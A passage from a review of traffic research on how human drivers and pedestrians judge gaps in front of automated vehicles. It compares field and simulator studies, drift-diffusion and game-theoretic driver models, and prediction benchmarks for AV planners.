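The other positive result comes from *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), a field study in the Netherlands. Eighteen men sat in their own cars in a parking lot beside a straight rural road. A Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h, and each man lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run. In the runs presented as automated, the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving"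 sticker on the side, and the driver held the wheel low, where his hands were harder to see.

Participants signalled smaller critical gaps in front of the supposed AV. The reported test statistic (Z = −3.419) implies that at least 15 of the 18 did so on average. The method measures the critical gap almost directly instead of inferring it from accepted and rejected gaps. But nobody pulled out, so participants took no risk by signalling a small gap.

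Before the last three of the six AV runs, nine participants read that the vehicle detected its surroundings fully and drove very safely. Their average critical gap in front of the AV fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. Eight others read that it could not always detect its surroundings, and their average did not change significantly (6.72 to 6.54 seconds). These eight said they felt safe because a person was still at the wheel. The two groups already differed by 2.1 seconds before reading the texts, so comparing them gives little evidence about the texts' effect.

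### A difference that depended on how the AVs drove

Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) tested 95 drivers in a simulator who knew what an AV looked like but had not been told how it would drive, so they had to learn that from experience. Each drive took 10 to 12 minutes and followed motorways and rural roads to three T-junctions, where the participant turned right into traffic on a major road.

The study is also a chapter of a dissertation by Reddy (2025), *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*. In three of each participant's four drives, half of the vehicles were AVs. One group of participants met defensive AVs, which kept 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, another met aggressive AVs, which kept 1.5 seconds, and a third met both kinds. Even the aggressive AVs followed no more closely than the human-driven vehicles, which kept between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The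 AVs looked distinctive in some drives and like ordinary cars in others.

At the junctions, the software drew the gaps at random between 3 and 10 seconds, whatever the AVs' driving style, so any effect of style must come from what participants had seen on the way. The table gives participants' average critical gaps in drives where the AVs used their own driving style.

| AVs' driving style | In front of a recognisable AV | In front of an HDV in the same traffic | When AVs looked like ordinary cars |
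|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 6.15 s | 6.66 s | 6.53 s |
| Mixed | 6.32 s | 6.76 s | 6.48 s |
| Aggressive | 6.86 s | 6.69 s | 6.31 s |

Participants wanted a gap 0.7 seconds longer in front of a recognisable AV if they had been driving among aggressive AVs. The AVs' style made almost no difference to the gaps participants wanted in front of HDVs in the same traffic. They apparently formed a view of AVs in a few minutes and applied it only to vehicles that looked automated.

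The results also suggest that labelling a vehicle as automated affects the gaps drivers accept. Drivers in defensive traffic accepted gaps about half a second shorter in front of an AV than in front of an HDV, while those in aggressive traffic wanted slightly longer gaps in front of an AV. Reddy and colleagues did not test these differences, because their test requires independent samples and the same people contributed to both the AV and HDV figures.

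When AVs looked like ordinary cars, drivers in aggressive traffic had smaller critical gaps than those in defensive traffic, and may have been copying the vehicles around them. The difference only just exceeded the test's threshold (0.131 against 0.130) and was one of twelve comparisons between driving styles, so it is weak evidence.

Mohammad and colleagues list this study among those that found no difference between AVs and HDVs. Recognisability alone did have no significant effect on the gaps people accepted, but this classification leaves out the effect of recognisability combined with driving style.

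They also list two studies of pedestrians, whose results are closer to null. Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, had pedestrians meet a real car made to look automated by a "self-driving" sign or a driver reading a newspaper. In interviews, pedestrians said they had taken these into account, but their critical gaps did not differ between vehicles. Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019), in *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, showed 55 people 360-degree videos and found no difference in their intentions to cross. Stating an intention is a weaker test than crossing, and pedestrians and drivers may judge differently whether a vehicle will stop.

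### Whether the briefing explains the conflict

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that these results may differ because Soni's and Trende's participants had received information about how AVs behave, whereas the studies without such information found no difference. The conditions of the four driver studies do not fit this explanation well.

| Study and condition | Briefing on the AV's behaviour | AV recognisable | AV drove differently | Gaps in front of the AV |
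|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trende and colleagues, time limit | yes | assumed | no | smaller |
| Trende and colleagues, no time limit | yes | assumed | no | no clear difference |
| Soni and colleagues, before information | no | yes | no | smaller |
| Soni and colleagues, after praise of the AV | yes | yes | no | smaller still |
| Reddy and colleagues | no | in two of four drives | yes, before the junction | depended on style |
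| Mohammad and colleagues, overtaking | no | yes | no | no clear difference |

Trende's participants had the same briefing in both blocks but favoured the AVs only under the time limit, so the briefing alone was not enough to produce that preference. A briefing may not be necessary either, because critical gaps in Soni's test were already smaller in front of the AV before participants had read anything about its behaviour.

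The evidence for those early runs is weaker than it appears, though. Soni and colleagues report a Z of −5.232, but with 18 pairs the test cannot give a Z beyond −3.72. They must have counted repeated runs by the same driver as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Participants had also seen pictures of the "AV" and the "HDV" that morning and could probably guess the hypothesis.

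Favourable information about the AV seems to strengthen the effect. After reading it, drivers in Soni's study also left a smaller gap when they overtook the AV and returned to their lane in front of it, 1.3 seconds compared with 1.7 before.

A better explanation may be how much the driver stood to gain from the AV's caution. In Trende's experiment, participants could use the gap only if the next car braked, and those in a hurry had a reason to rely on that. Soni and colleagues similarly found effects when participants pulled out or returned to their lane in front of the AV, where the AV would have to keep a safe distance, but not when participants followed it.

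An overtaking driver is also in front of the oncoming AV, so this argument alone predicts that drivers will accept smaller gaps when overtaking. But an AV can help much less in overtaking than at a junction. In the overtaking experiment, two seconds of strong braking delayed the meeting by only 0.6 seconds on average, whereas at a junction the car behind only needs to slow to the speed of the car that pulled out. A driver might fully trust an AV to brake and still see little point in relying on it at 280 m. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could give the same drivers the same briefing and vary how much the AV's braking would help them.

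### Roads and simulators

The difference between roads and simulators doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because both settings have produced both findings. On the road, drivers in Soni's test accepted smaller gaps, but pedestrians who met a real car posing as an AV did not change the gaps they accepted.

Studies of car following have had similarly mixed results. Soni and colleagues summarise three road tests, with nine or ten drivers each, in which at least some drivers followed an AV more closely than a human-driven vehicle. In their own study, drivers kept the same distance behind both on average. According to Reddy, Wen and colleagues (2022) also found shorter time gaps behind AVs in recordings of real traffic.

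The critical gaps in the two experiments are not comparable. Soni's is the time until one approaching car arrives, while Reddy's is the whole gap between two cars on the major road, including the part that has already passed when the driver pulls out. An equally cautious driver would therefore have a larger critical gap in Reddy's experiment.

All these driver experiments also made the AV easier to identify than it would be in everyday traffic, or assumed that participants would identify it. Soni and colleagues doubt that drivers would recognise an AV without a briefing. The Waymo recordings of drivers cutting in ahead of AVs avoid this problem, since nobody briefed those drivers, but the gaps in the recordings also depend on how much room the AVs leave.

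Even differences of this size can matter for traffic. Reddy used the gap acceptance measured in the simulator to simulate traffic at a T-junction. When aggressive AVs made up 75% of the traffic, including drivers' reactions to them increased the simulated delay on the minor road by up to 75%.

### Where a belief could enter the model

In a drift-diffusion model, a belief about AVs could lower θ, so that the same gap gives stronger evidence for going. It could instead move the starting point closer to "go", or lower a decision boundary so that the driver decides on less evidence.

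The table shows this for a simplified driver model with constant drift rates. In front of an HDV, the evidence starts at zero between boundaries at +1.2 and −1.2, with a drift rate of −0.5 for a poor gap and +0.5 for a good one. Each change is just large enough to raise the probability of accepting the poor gap from 23% to 35%. The times are averages for the poor gap and exclude non-decision time.

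| Effect of believing the vehicle is an AV | P(go), poor gap | Time to go | Time to stay | P(go), good gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 1.29 s | 1.29 s | 77% |
| Lower θ | 35% | 1.40 s | 1.40 s | 86% |
| Starting point nearer to "go" | 35% | 1.03 s | 1.49 s | 86% |
| Both boundaries lower | 35% | 0.37 s | 0.37 s | 65% |
| Only the "go" boundary lower | 35% | 0.82 s | 1.06 s | 80% |

Response times can distinguish a lower θ from a shifted starting point when choices alone cannot, as with the driver's own speed in the overtaking model. A lower θ makes decisions slower for the poor gap but quicker for the good one, for which the average time falls from 1.29 to 1.15 seconds. A shifted starting point makes acceptances quicker and rejections slower for both gaps.

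Lowering both decision boundaries speeds up every decision and makes the driver less likely to accept the good gap. This describes a driver who pays less attention to AVs, not one who exploits their caution. Lowering only the boundary for going makes the driver more likely to accept either gap and speeds up all decisions on the poor gap.

With the left-turn model's α of 0.55, the change in θ in the table is 0.44 seconds, close to the half-second difference between AVs and HDVs in Reddy's defensive traffic. Detecting an effect of that size in response times would take a large experiment. If response times vary as much as in Sevenster's overtaking experiment, researchers would need about 230 acceptances per vehicle type to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.26 seconds by which a shifted starting point speeds up acceptances. Detecting the 0.11 seconds from a lower θ would take about 1,400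 decisions per type. These figures are low because they treat every decision as independent.

Trende, Soni and Reddy reported no response times. Response times would also be hard to define in Trende's and Reddy's experiments, because a driver watching a stream of cars can choose a gap well before it arrives. They are easier to define in the left-turn and overtaking set-ups, where a single vehicle suddenly comes into view. Mohammad and colleagues found no difference in response times between AVs and HDVs, but the label had not changed drivers' choices either, so there was no effect to attribute to any part of the model.

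How an experiment presents the label may determine which model parameter the belief changes. A belief can shift the starting point only if the driver knows what kind of vehicle is coming before seeing the gap, as Mohammad's participants did. In mixed traffic, the driver sees the vehicle and the gap together, so a starting-point effect found in separate sessions could disappear on a real road. A lower θ could persist, but it would take effect only after the driver recognised the AV.

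### Drivers who react in opposite ways

*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) compared simulator drivers individually and found that more than 90% changed their behaviour significantly among AVs but, as in Mohammad's overtaking experiment, not all in the same way.

Half of Soni's participants followed the AV at a greater distance than the HDV and half at a smaller one. This doesn't prove that they held opposite beliefs about AVs, because chance would produce the same split if the label had no effect. A split is better evidence of a real difference between drivers when something measured beforehand predicts it. In one of the road tests that Soni and colleagues summarise, with ten drivers in China, those who believed in AVs followed them more closely, sceptics kept further away, and neutral drivers did not change their distance.

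Soni's data do not clearly support trust as a predictor of the smaller gaps drivers accept in front of an AV. Among the less aggressive drivers, those who trusted the AV more signalled smaller critical gaps (a correlation of −0.37), but trust in the human-driven car had nearly the same correlation (−0.32). Participants also reported equal trust in the two vehicles, although they accepted smaller gaps in front of the AV.

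A model can allow for opposite reactions by giving each driver a separate shift in θ for AVs and estimating both the average shift and its spread. If half of drivers lowered θ by 0.44 seconds and the other half raised it by the same amount, the average shift would be zero. In the simplified example, the drivers who lowered θ would accept the poor gap 35% of the time and the others 14%. An AV that predicted 23% for everybody would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

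### Beliefs that change with experience

Most of the participants had little experience of AVs, so their behaviour reflects expectations that they had hardly been able to check. Mohammad's participants, for example, rated their familiarity with AVs at 2.4 out of 5.

Reddy's results suggest that such expectations can change within a ten-minute drive. In Soni's road test, drivers who had followed the AV before overtaking it left less room in front of it over successive encounters (a correlation of −0.51 between headway and encounter number). Drivers who overtook without first slowing down showed no such trend. There is no similar analysis for the human-driven car, so some of the change could come from practice with the test.

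Drivers will learn from how AVs respond. A driver who finds that AVs always brake when he or she pulls out has reason to accept smaller gaps next time, while AVs that hold their speed give drivers reason to stop accepting such gaps. The AVs in the overtaking experiment were scripted, so participants could learn only that pulling out did not change what the AV did. Trende and colleagues warn of a more dangerous outcome, in which drivers learn to overestimate how quickly an AV can react or to rely on it when a sensor has failed.

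A shift in θ measured today may therefore be out of date after drivers have spent a few months among AVs, or after a software update changes how readily AVs give way. Researchers could track this change by fitting early and late encounters separately, or by letting θ depend on how many AVs a driver has met and how often those AVs yielded. Reddy et al. and Aramrattana et al. both call for longer observation. Their experiments each covered a single session, which is too short to show whether the shift stabilises.

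## Testing the models on new drivers, new situations and vehicles that respond

The drift-diffusion models for left turns and for overtaking use the same formula for the drift rate, α × (TTA + β × distance − θ). If the formula captures how drivers judge gaps in general, parameter values estimated in one experiment should be of some use in another.

### One formula, three sets of numbers

The table compares the best left-turn model of Zgonnikov and colleagues, fitted to encounters with AVs, with the two overtaking models that Mohammad and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024. The last three rows follow from the fitted values.

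| | Left turn | Overtaking, 2023 | Overtaking, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 80 m | 160 or 220 m | 240 or 280 m |
| Typical starting TTA | 4.5 or 5.5 s | 16 or 22 s | 6 or 10 s |
| β, the seconds of TTA that one metre is worth | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| θ | 6.8 | 47 | 148 |
| Effect of one extra second on the drift rate | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Effect of one extra metre on the drift rate | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
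| TTA at which the evidence changes direction, at the average starting distance | 6.4 s | 26 s | 13 s |

θ is 22 times as large in the 2024 overtaking model as in the left-turn model, but overtaking drivers do not want a gap 22 times as long. θ has to offset the distance term as well as the TTA, and at 260 m the distance term alone comes to 135. The remaining 13 seconds is only twice the left-turn figure. The 26 seconds from 2023 is harder to compare, because the oncoming car started from a standstill.

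β increases about a hundredfold because one metre counts for nine times as much in the 2024 overtaking model as in the left-turn model, and one second for an eleventh as much. Some of this could be real, since overtaking drivers can hardly see a vehicle's speed from 260 m.

Some of the experiments could measure β better than others. At constant speed, distance equals speed times TTA, so the two cues shrink together, and researchers can separate their effects only by comparing vehicles that start with different combinations of the two. Every AV in the left-turn analysis started 80 m away. In the 2023 overtaking data, the more distant car also had the longer TTA. Only the 2024 experiment varied the two independently, and its starting distances differed by just 40 m.

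Bontje and Zgonnikov's left-turn model, fitted to distances of 70 and 90 m, has a β of 0.109. This is 22 times the value from the left turns with AVs but nearly equal to the value from the 2023 overtaking data, so the manoeuvre alone does not determine β.

The coefficients also depend on the type of model. In the logistic regression on the 2024 overtaking data, one metre of distance has the same effect as about 0.17 seconds of TTA, a third of the 0.52 seconds given by the drift-diffusion model's coefficients. The regression uses only the starting values, whereas in the drift-diffusion model a vehicle with a longer TTA also closes the distance more slowly, which adds evidence for going at every later moment. Over a 1.5-second decision, each second of starting TTA therefore has about 2.7 times its direct effect. One metre is then equivalent to 0.19 seconds, so the two models largely agree.

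Using parameter values from the wrong experiment gives very inaccurate predictions. With the 2024 overtaking values, the drift rate for a left-turning driver facing an AV 80 m and 5.5 seconds away is −5, so the driver would practically never turn. In the experiment, a typical participant turned 67% of the time. With the left-turn values, more than 80% of drivers would overtake when the oncoming vehicle is 240 m and 6 seconds away, whereas a typical participant overtook 16% of the time.

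Even the two overtaking models are not interchangeable. A rough calculation using the 2023 parameter values, with the drift rate held at its starting value, predicts acceptance rates of 30% to 50% across the four gaps in the 2024 experiment. The regression for a typical participant gives 16% to 81%. The 2023 values rank the gaps in about the right order, but they make drivers seem much less sensitive to the differences between them.

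So the formula has transferred in the sense that researchers could refit it each time, which is a mild test for a model with seven to nine adjustable values. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications and report that most models were never tested beyond the data used to fit them. They list no test of an overtaking model on new data without refitting. They do describe one for pedestrians, in which Tian and colleagues (2025) reused an evidence-accumulation model without refitting it. That model matched the new data in fewer conditions than a simpler model based on a perceptual threshold.

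The held-out nudge test in the left-turn experiment used new AV movements but the same participants, so it did not test the model on new drivers. Zgonnikov and colleagues say they chose this design because they expect designers to use the model mainly to predict responses to new manoeuvres. They also say that predicting the responses of new participants would be harder because people differ so much.

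### Benchmarks for predicting the decision

An AV has to predict a driver's decision before the driver makes it. Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023) compared six models on this task in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*. They used drone recordings of lane changes on German motorways and of drivers entering German roundabouts, along with the simulated left turns from 2022.

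Two of the models, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, were neural networks that predict a vehicle's path. The other four predict only whether the driver accepts the gap. They were a logistic regression, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a deep belief network (another kind of neural network) and a combination of the other five models.

The researchers trained each model on 80% of the encounters and tested it on the rest. In one version they chose the test encounters at random, and in the other they chose the least intuitive ones, where drivers accepted the smallest gaps or rejected the largest.

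They used several measures, three of which matter most here:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AUC | Probability that the model gives a randomly chosen accepted gap a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. |
| Average displacement error | Average distance in metres between the predicted and the actual positions |
| True negative rate under perfect recall | Share of rejected gaps that the model classifies correctly when its threshold is low enough to catch every accepted gap |

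The researchers devised the last measure, which is the share of waiting drivers that a model classifies correctly when it is set to catch every driver who goes. Suppose that 30 of 100 drivers pull out in front of the AV, and that a model set to catch all 30 also wrongly predicts that 56 of the 70 waiting drivers will go. It classifies the other 14 correctly, so the rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%. An AV relying on this model would avoid needless braking for one in five waiting drivers without missing any who go.

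Logistic regression had the highest AUC in all 16 comparisons on random test sets, but in only two of the 16 on unintuitive behaviour. AgentFormer has ten times as many trainable parameters as Trajectron++ but did consistently worse, possibly because the datasets were too small for it. At the last moment when a prediction could still be useful, no model did much better than guessing on the unintuitive cases, which are the ones an AV most needs to get right.

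Schumann and colleagues left out drift-diffusion models because they could not fit one in a reasonable time to data in which almost every encounter has its own speeds and distances. A second comparison, *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023), included a related model called Commotions, which simulates both vehicles. Each simulated driver has a noisy view of the other vehicle and considers a few possible accelerations. The driver weighs how good the outcomes would be for both drivers and changes speed only when enough evidence for a change has built up.

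The researchers tested Commotions on roundabouts, the simulated left turns and a simulated crossroads. At roundabouts, its predicted positions were off by 1.08 m on average, compared with 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for logistic regression. Commotions predicted only whether and when a driver would go, and the researchers used versions of Trajectron++ to turn those predictions into paths, so its lower error is less impressive than it sounds.

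In predicting whether drivers accepted the gap, Commotions was significantly better than logistic regression in one of eight comparisons on random test sets and worse in two. On unintuitive behaviour, it was better in six of eight and worse in none. A model with built-in assumptions about how people decide, such as Commotions, therefore seems to cope better with cases unlike its training data. Commotions had no such advantage over Trajectron++, which was better in two of the eight comparisons on unintuitive behaviour and worse in none. Trajectron++ also received the vehicles' two-dimensional positions, which may have helped it.

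Bontje and colleagues point out that this comparison does not show what evidence accumulation contributes to Commotions. They cite a 2026 model of collision avoidance, also by Schumann and colleagues, that comes closer to showing this. Without accumulation, the model's simulated drivers responded much faster than real ones. The full model largely matched new data from an intersection without retuning.

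In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark from gap acceptance to traffic in general, with 12 datasets. Users can test a model in places it wasn't trained on, or against an adversarial vehicle meant to mislead it. They found that leading prediction models were vulnerable to both kinds of test, and that predicting all the vehicles in a scene together improves the prediction of interactions. Neither of the 2023 comparisons included overtaking into oncoming traffic.

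### What the models leave out

The drift-diffusion models of overtaking stop when the evidence first reaches a decision boundary, so they cannot represent changes of mind or aborted overtakes. An obvious fix is to let evidence keep building up after the first decision, as Bontje and Zgonnikov did to explain drivers' confidence ratings, and to reverse the decision if the evidence moves far enough the other way.

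This may work for a driver waiting to turn left, but for an overtaking driver it would predict far too many aborted manoeuvres. Suppose the oncoming vehicle starts 280 m and 6 seconds away and the driver commits to overtaking after 1.5 seconds. With the 2024 values, the drift rate is by then −1.7 and still falling, so the evidence would return to neutral in about 0.7 seconds. Almost every simulated driver would abort, compared with 17% in Farah's simulator data.

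The formula fails here because a driver who has already pulled out must now compare the time needed to finish with the time needed to drop back, and both depend on the ego vehicle's speed and its position beside the lead vehicle. Farah's logistic model of aborted overtakes and the execution step of Llorca and colleagues treat this as a separate decision, but neither describes how that decision develops over time. Bontje and colleagues describe models of steering and car following in which accumulation restarts after each adjustment. This would suit a driver who pulls out, reconsiders and brakes, but the review includes no such model of overtaking.

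The overtaking models also omit the lead vehicle, but some models of emergency braking and steering include one. Li and colleagues (2024) used a drift rate that depended on both the lead vehicle and the conflicting one. Only the versions with both vehicles and a starting point that depended on speed reproduced drivers' faster braking at higher speeds. Huang and colleagues (2025) also included the surrounding vehicles, and their model captured drivers' choice to steer when the lead vehicle braked but not when another vehicle cut in.

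Drivers differ widely in their willingness to overtake. The standard errors in the 2024 overtaking regression imply that the log-odds of overtaking vary between drivers with a standard deviation of roughly 1. If a typical driver accepts a given gap half the time, about one driver in six would accept it more than 73% of the time, and another one in six less than 27% of the time.

Researchers could fit each driver separately, but the 2024 data contain only about 100 usable decisions per person from which to estimate eight parameters. A hierarchical model would use the data better. It assumes that each driver's values come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the individual values. Zgonnikov and colleagues recommend both approaches. An AV usually meets a given driver once, so the distribution is more useful for it than any individual's values.

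The models also start too late, because Mohammad and colleagues assume that the driver already wants to overtake when the oncoming vehicle comes into view. Their experiments ensured this, but on the road an AV would have to infer it. Farah and Toledo's two-step model gives the probability that a driver wants to overtake, but not when that wish begins.

Schumann and colleagues had the same problem with the motorway recordings, where most drivers stayed in their lane. They made a second version of the data that kept only drivers who had evidently considered changing lanes, because they either changed after the other vehicle had passed or braked behind a slower one. The models' AUC was higher on this version, but their accuracy was lower. In the full data, a model could achieve high accuracy by predicting that nobody would change lanes.

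### When the oncoming vehicle responds

All the drift-diffusion models fitted to left turns and overtaking treat the oncoming vehicle's path as given. Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, calls this the one-way interaction assumption, because one driver responds to an environment that does not react to them.

An engineer could easily simulate a vehicle that responds to the driver by running the driver model and the AV's controller together and updating each from the other's latest position. But the driver model may not predict how people behave in that situation, because researchers estimated its parameters from people facing vehicles that ignored them. People facing a vehicle that responds can do things those participants had no reason to do, such as edging forward to see whether it slows. Siebinga accordingly argues that joining several single-driver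 models does not necessarily reproduce the dynamics between drivers.

Game theory starts from both sides. Suppose a driver waiting to turn left and an AV with the right of way have the following payoffs, chosen only for illustration:

| | AV brakes | AV holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | driver +1, AV −1 | driver −20, AV −20 |
| Driver waits | driver 0, AV −1 | driver 0, AV 0 |

There are two stable outcomes: the driver goes and the AV brakes, or the driver waits and the AV holds its speed. Which one occurs depends on what each predicts the other will do. The driver does better by going only if the AV's probability of braking is above 95% (20 ÷ 21). The AV does better by braking if the driver's probability of going is above 5%.

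A drift-diffusion model does not represent this mutual dependence. However, the game does not predict how long either side takes to decide, so modellers repeat it at short intervals as the vehicles approach.

Siebinga has more basic objections to game-theoretic models. Game theory was developed for one-off decisions, whereas drivers negotiate continuously. The usual models also assume that drivers are rational, always choose the best option and do not communicate. Siebinga cites evidence that people do not optimise their behaviour from moment to moment, and that communication is an important part of traffic interactions.

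His alternative, the communication-enabled interaction model, describes two drivers merging into one lane. Each has a plan for their own movement, which the other can partly infer from the vehicle's motion. Each driver uses this information to form a probabilistic belief about where the other vehicle will be. The belief and the driver's own plan together determine the perceived risk. The driver keeps to the plan while this risk stays below a personal threshold. When it rises above the threshold, the driver looks for a new plan that is good enough, not necessarily the best one.

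To test the model, Siebinga had pairs of people resolve merging conflicts in two linked simulators. They saw the road from above and could only accelerate and brake. They changed their acceleration in steps and held it constant in between. Which vehicle merged first depended mostly on the vehicles' starting speeds and positions and hardly on who was driving. A revised version of the model reproduced who went first, the gap the drivers kept and their acceleration. It also reproduced misunderstandings in which both drivers at first did the same thing.

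This is the most direct evidence on two-way interaction among these studies, but the task differed from overtaking in front of an AV. Both drivers were human, neither could steer, and they merged on a screen viewed from above, where a mistake did not carry the danger of a head-on collision. To represent such overtaking, the model would need to include steering, a lead vehicle and a description of how an AV forms its plans.

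Commotions also models both sides of the interaction, and Schumann and colleagues tested whether that helps. They compared a version in which the vehicle with priority responded to the other driver with one in which it kept its original speed. On the unintuitive cases, the version without a response was significantly better in 22% of 88 comparisons and worse in 7%.

This is weaker evidence against two-way models than it seems. The oncoming car in the simulated left turns kept a constant speed, so the one-way assumption was correct for that dataset. *STEP* reports that joint prediction helps with interactions, which supports two-way models. A fair test needs recordings in which the vehicle with priority sometimes gives way.

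### From the simulator to the road

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of simulator validity. A simulator may reproduce only the direction of an effect, such as more overtaking at longer distances, or it may also reproduce the size. The spread of fitted values above is a reason to doubt the sizes even before comparing them with real driving.

The road data support the direction of the effects more than their size. Llorca and colleagues applied the two-step structure to real overtakes, so it is not an artefact of simulators. However, the high rate of aborted overtakes in Farah's simulator suggests that simulators do affect risk-taking.

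The benchmark data show a similar contrast. Many of the gaps drivers accepted in the simulated left turns were so short that the approaching vehicle could no longer have braked safely to a stop. Few gaps accepted at the real roundabouts were this short, and drivers on the real motorways always left large safety margins. The manoeuvres also differ, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the contrast.

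Mohammad and colleagues support their distances of 240 and 280 m by citing Llorca and Farah's (2016) comparison of real and simulated passing. Even with realistic distances, the decision may still have been unrealistic, because participants had 130 opportunities to overtake, each with a lead vehicle that slowed on cue. Researchers would have to fit a model of choice and timing to real overtakes to know how much this matters.

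### Using the predictions, and being misled by them

A planner, the part of an AV's software that chooses its path, could simulate a driver's decision for each speed profile it is considering and pick the profile with the best expected result. Computing time is not an obstacle. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a prediction method for planners that takes less than 3.5 milliseconds to predict the movements of 15 vehicles over ten seconds. Its gap-acceptance component was right in 83.6% of cases.

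The harm from a prediction error depends on its direction. The AV brakes unnecessarily if it wrongly predicts that a driver will go, but the two may collide if it wrongly predicts that the driver will wait. With the payoffs above, the AV should brake once the probability of going exceeds 5%, so a model that predicts 3% when the true probability is 10% is dangerous, even though it is off by only seven percentage points and correctly predicts that the driver is more likely to wait.

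The left-turn model predicts too many turns in front of the faster AV when that AV accelerates for two seconds, which would make an AV using the model needlessly cautious. But the trials missing from its fit were mostly decisions to go, so an AV using the fitted values would tend to underestimate how often drivers turn.

Schumann and colleagues define the last moment at which a prediction is useful as the last point where the AV can still stop safely before the paths cross. For the slower AV in the left-turn experiment, braking at 4 m/s², that point comes 26 m before the crossing, 3.7 seconds after the AV appears. Most drivers who accept the gap have decided long before then, so the AV can often wait to see what the driver does.

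In overtaking, predicting the decision once the driver looks past the lead vehicle may be too late for the AV to prevent a collision by braking alone. At 118 km/h, an AV braking at the same rate needs 8.2 seconds to stop, but the vehicles would meet in 6, and an AV that has stopped in its own lane can still be hit. The AV would need to know earlier that the driver wants to overtake, which the drift-diffusion models assume rather than predict.

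Developers could also use the models to control the simulated drivers in virtual tests of AV software. Mohammad and colleagues see this as most valuable where real data are scarce or dangerous to collect, as with overtaking. The omissions matter more here than in planning. A simulated driver who never aborts will never swerve back towards the lead vehicle at the last moment, so developers cannot test how the AV copes with that. Simulating only an average driver would also miss rare failures, because that driver is too cautious. If a typical driver accepts a bad gap 1% of the time, the spread estimated above implies that about one driver in 40 accepts it 7% of the time or more.

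Zgonnikov and colleagues criticise researchers for almost never comparing the driver models inside interaction-aware controllers with the behaviour they are meant to predict. Siebinga made this comparison for one model that had learned what drivers value from examples of their driving, and found that it generalised poorly to recordings from a German motorway.

A test could mislead even if its simulated drivers were fitted to real traffic. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* reports that drivers in the Waymo recordings cut in front of the AV with a median gap of 7.58 m, 1.99 m less than in front of human-driven vehicles. Of the gaps in front of the AV, 68% were under 10 m, compared with 52% for human-driven vehicles. Whatever the cause of the difference, simulated drivers calibrated only on encounters between human drivers would leave the AV larger gaps than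 it meets on the road, so the test would be easier than real traffic.
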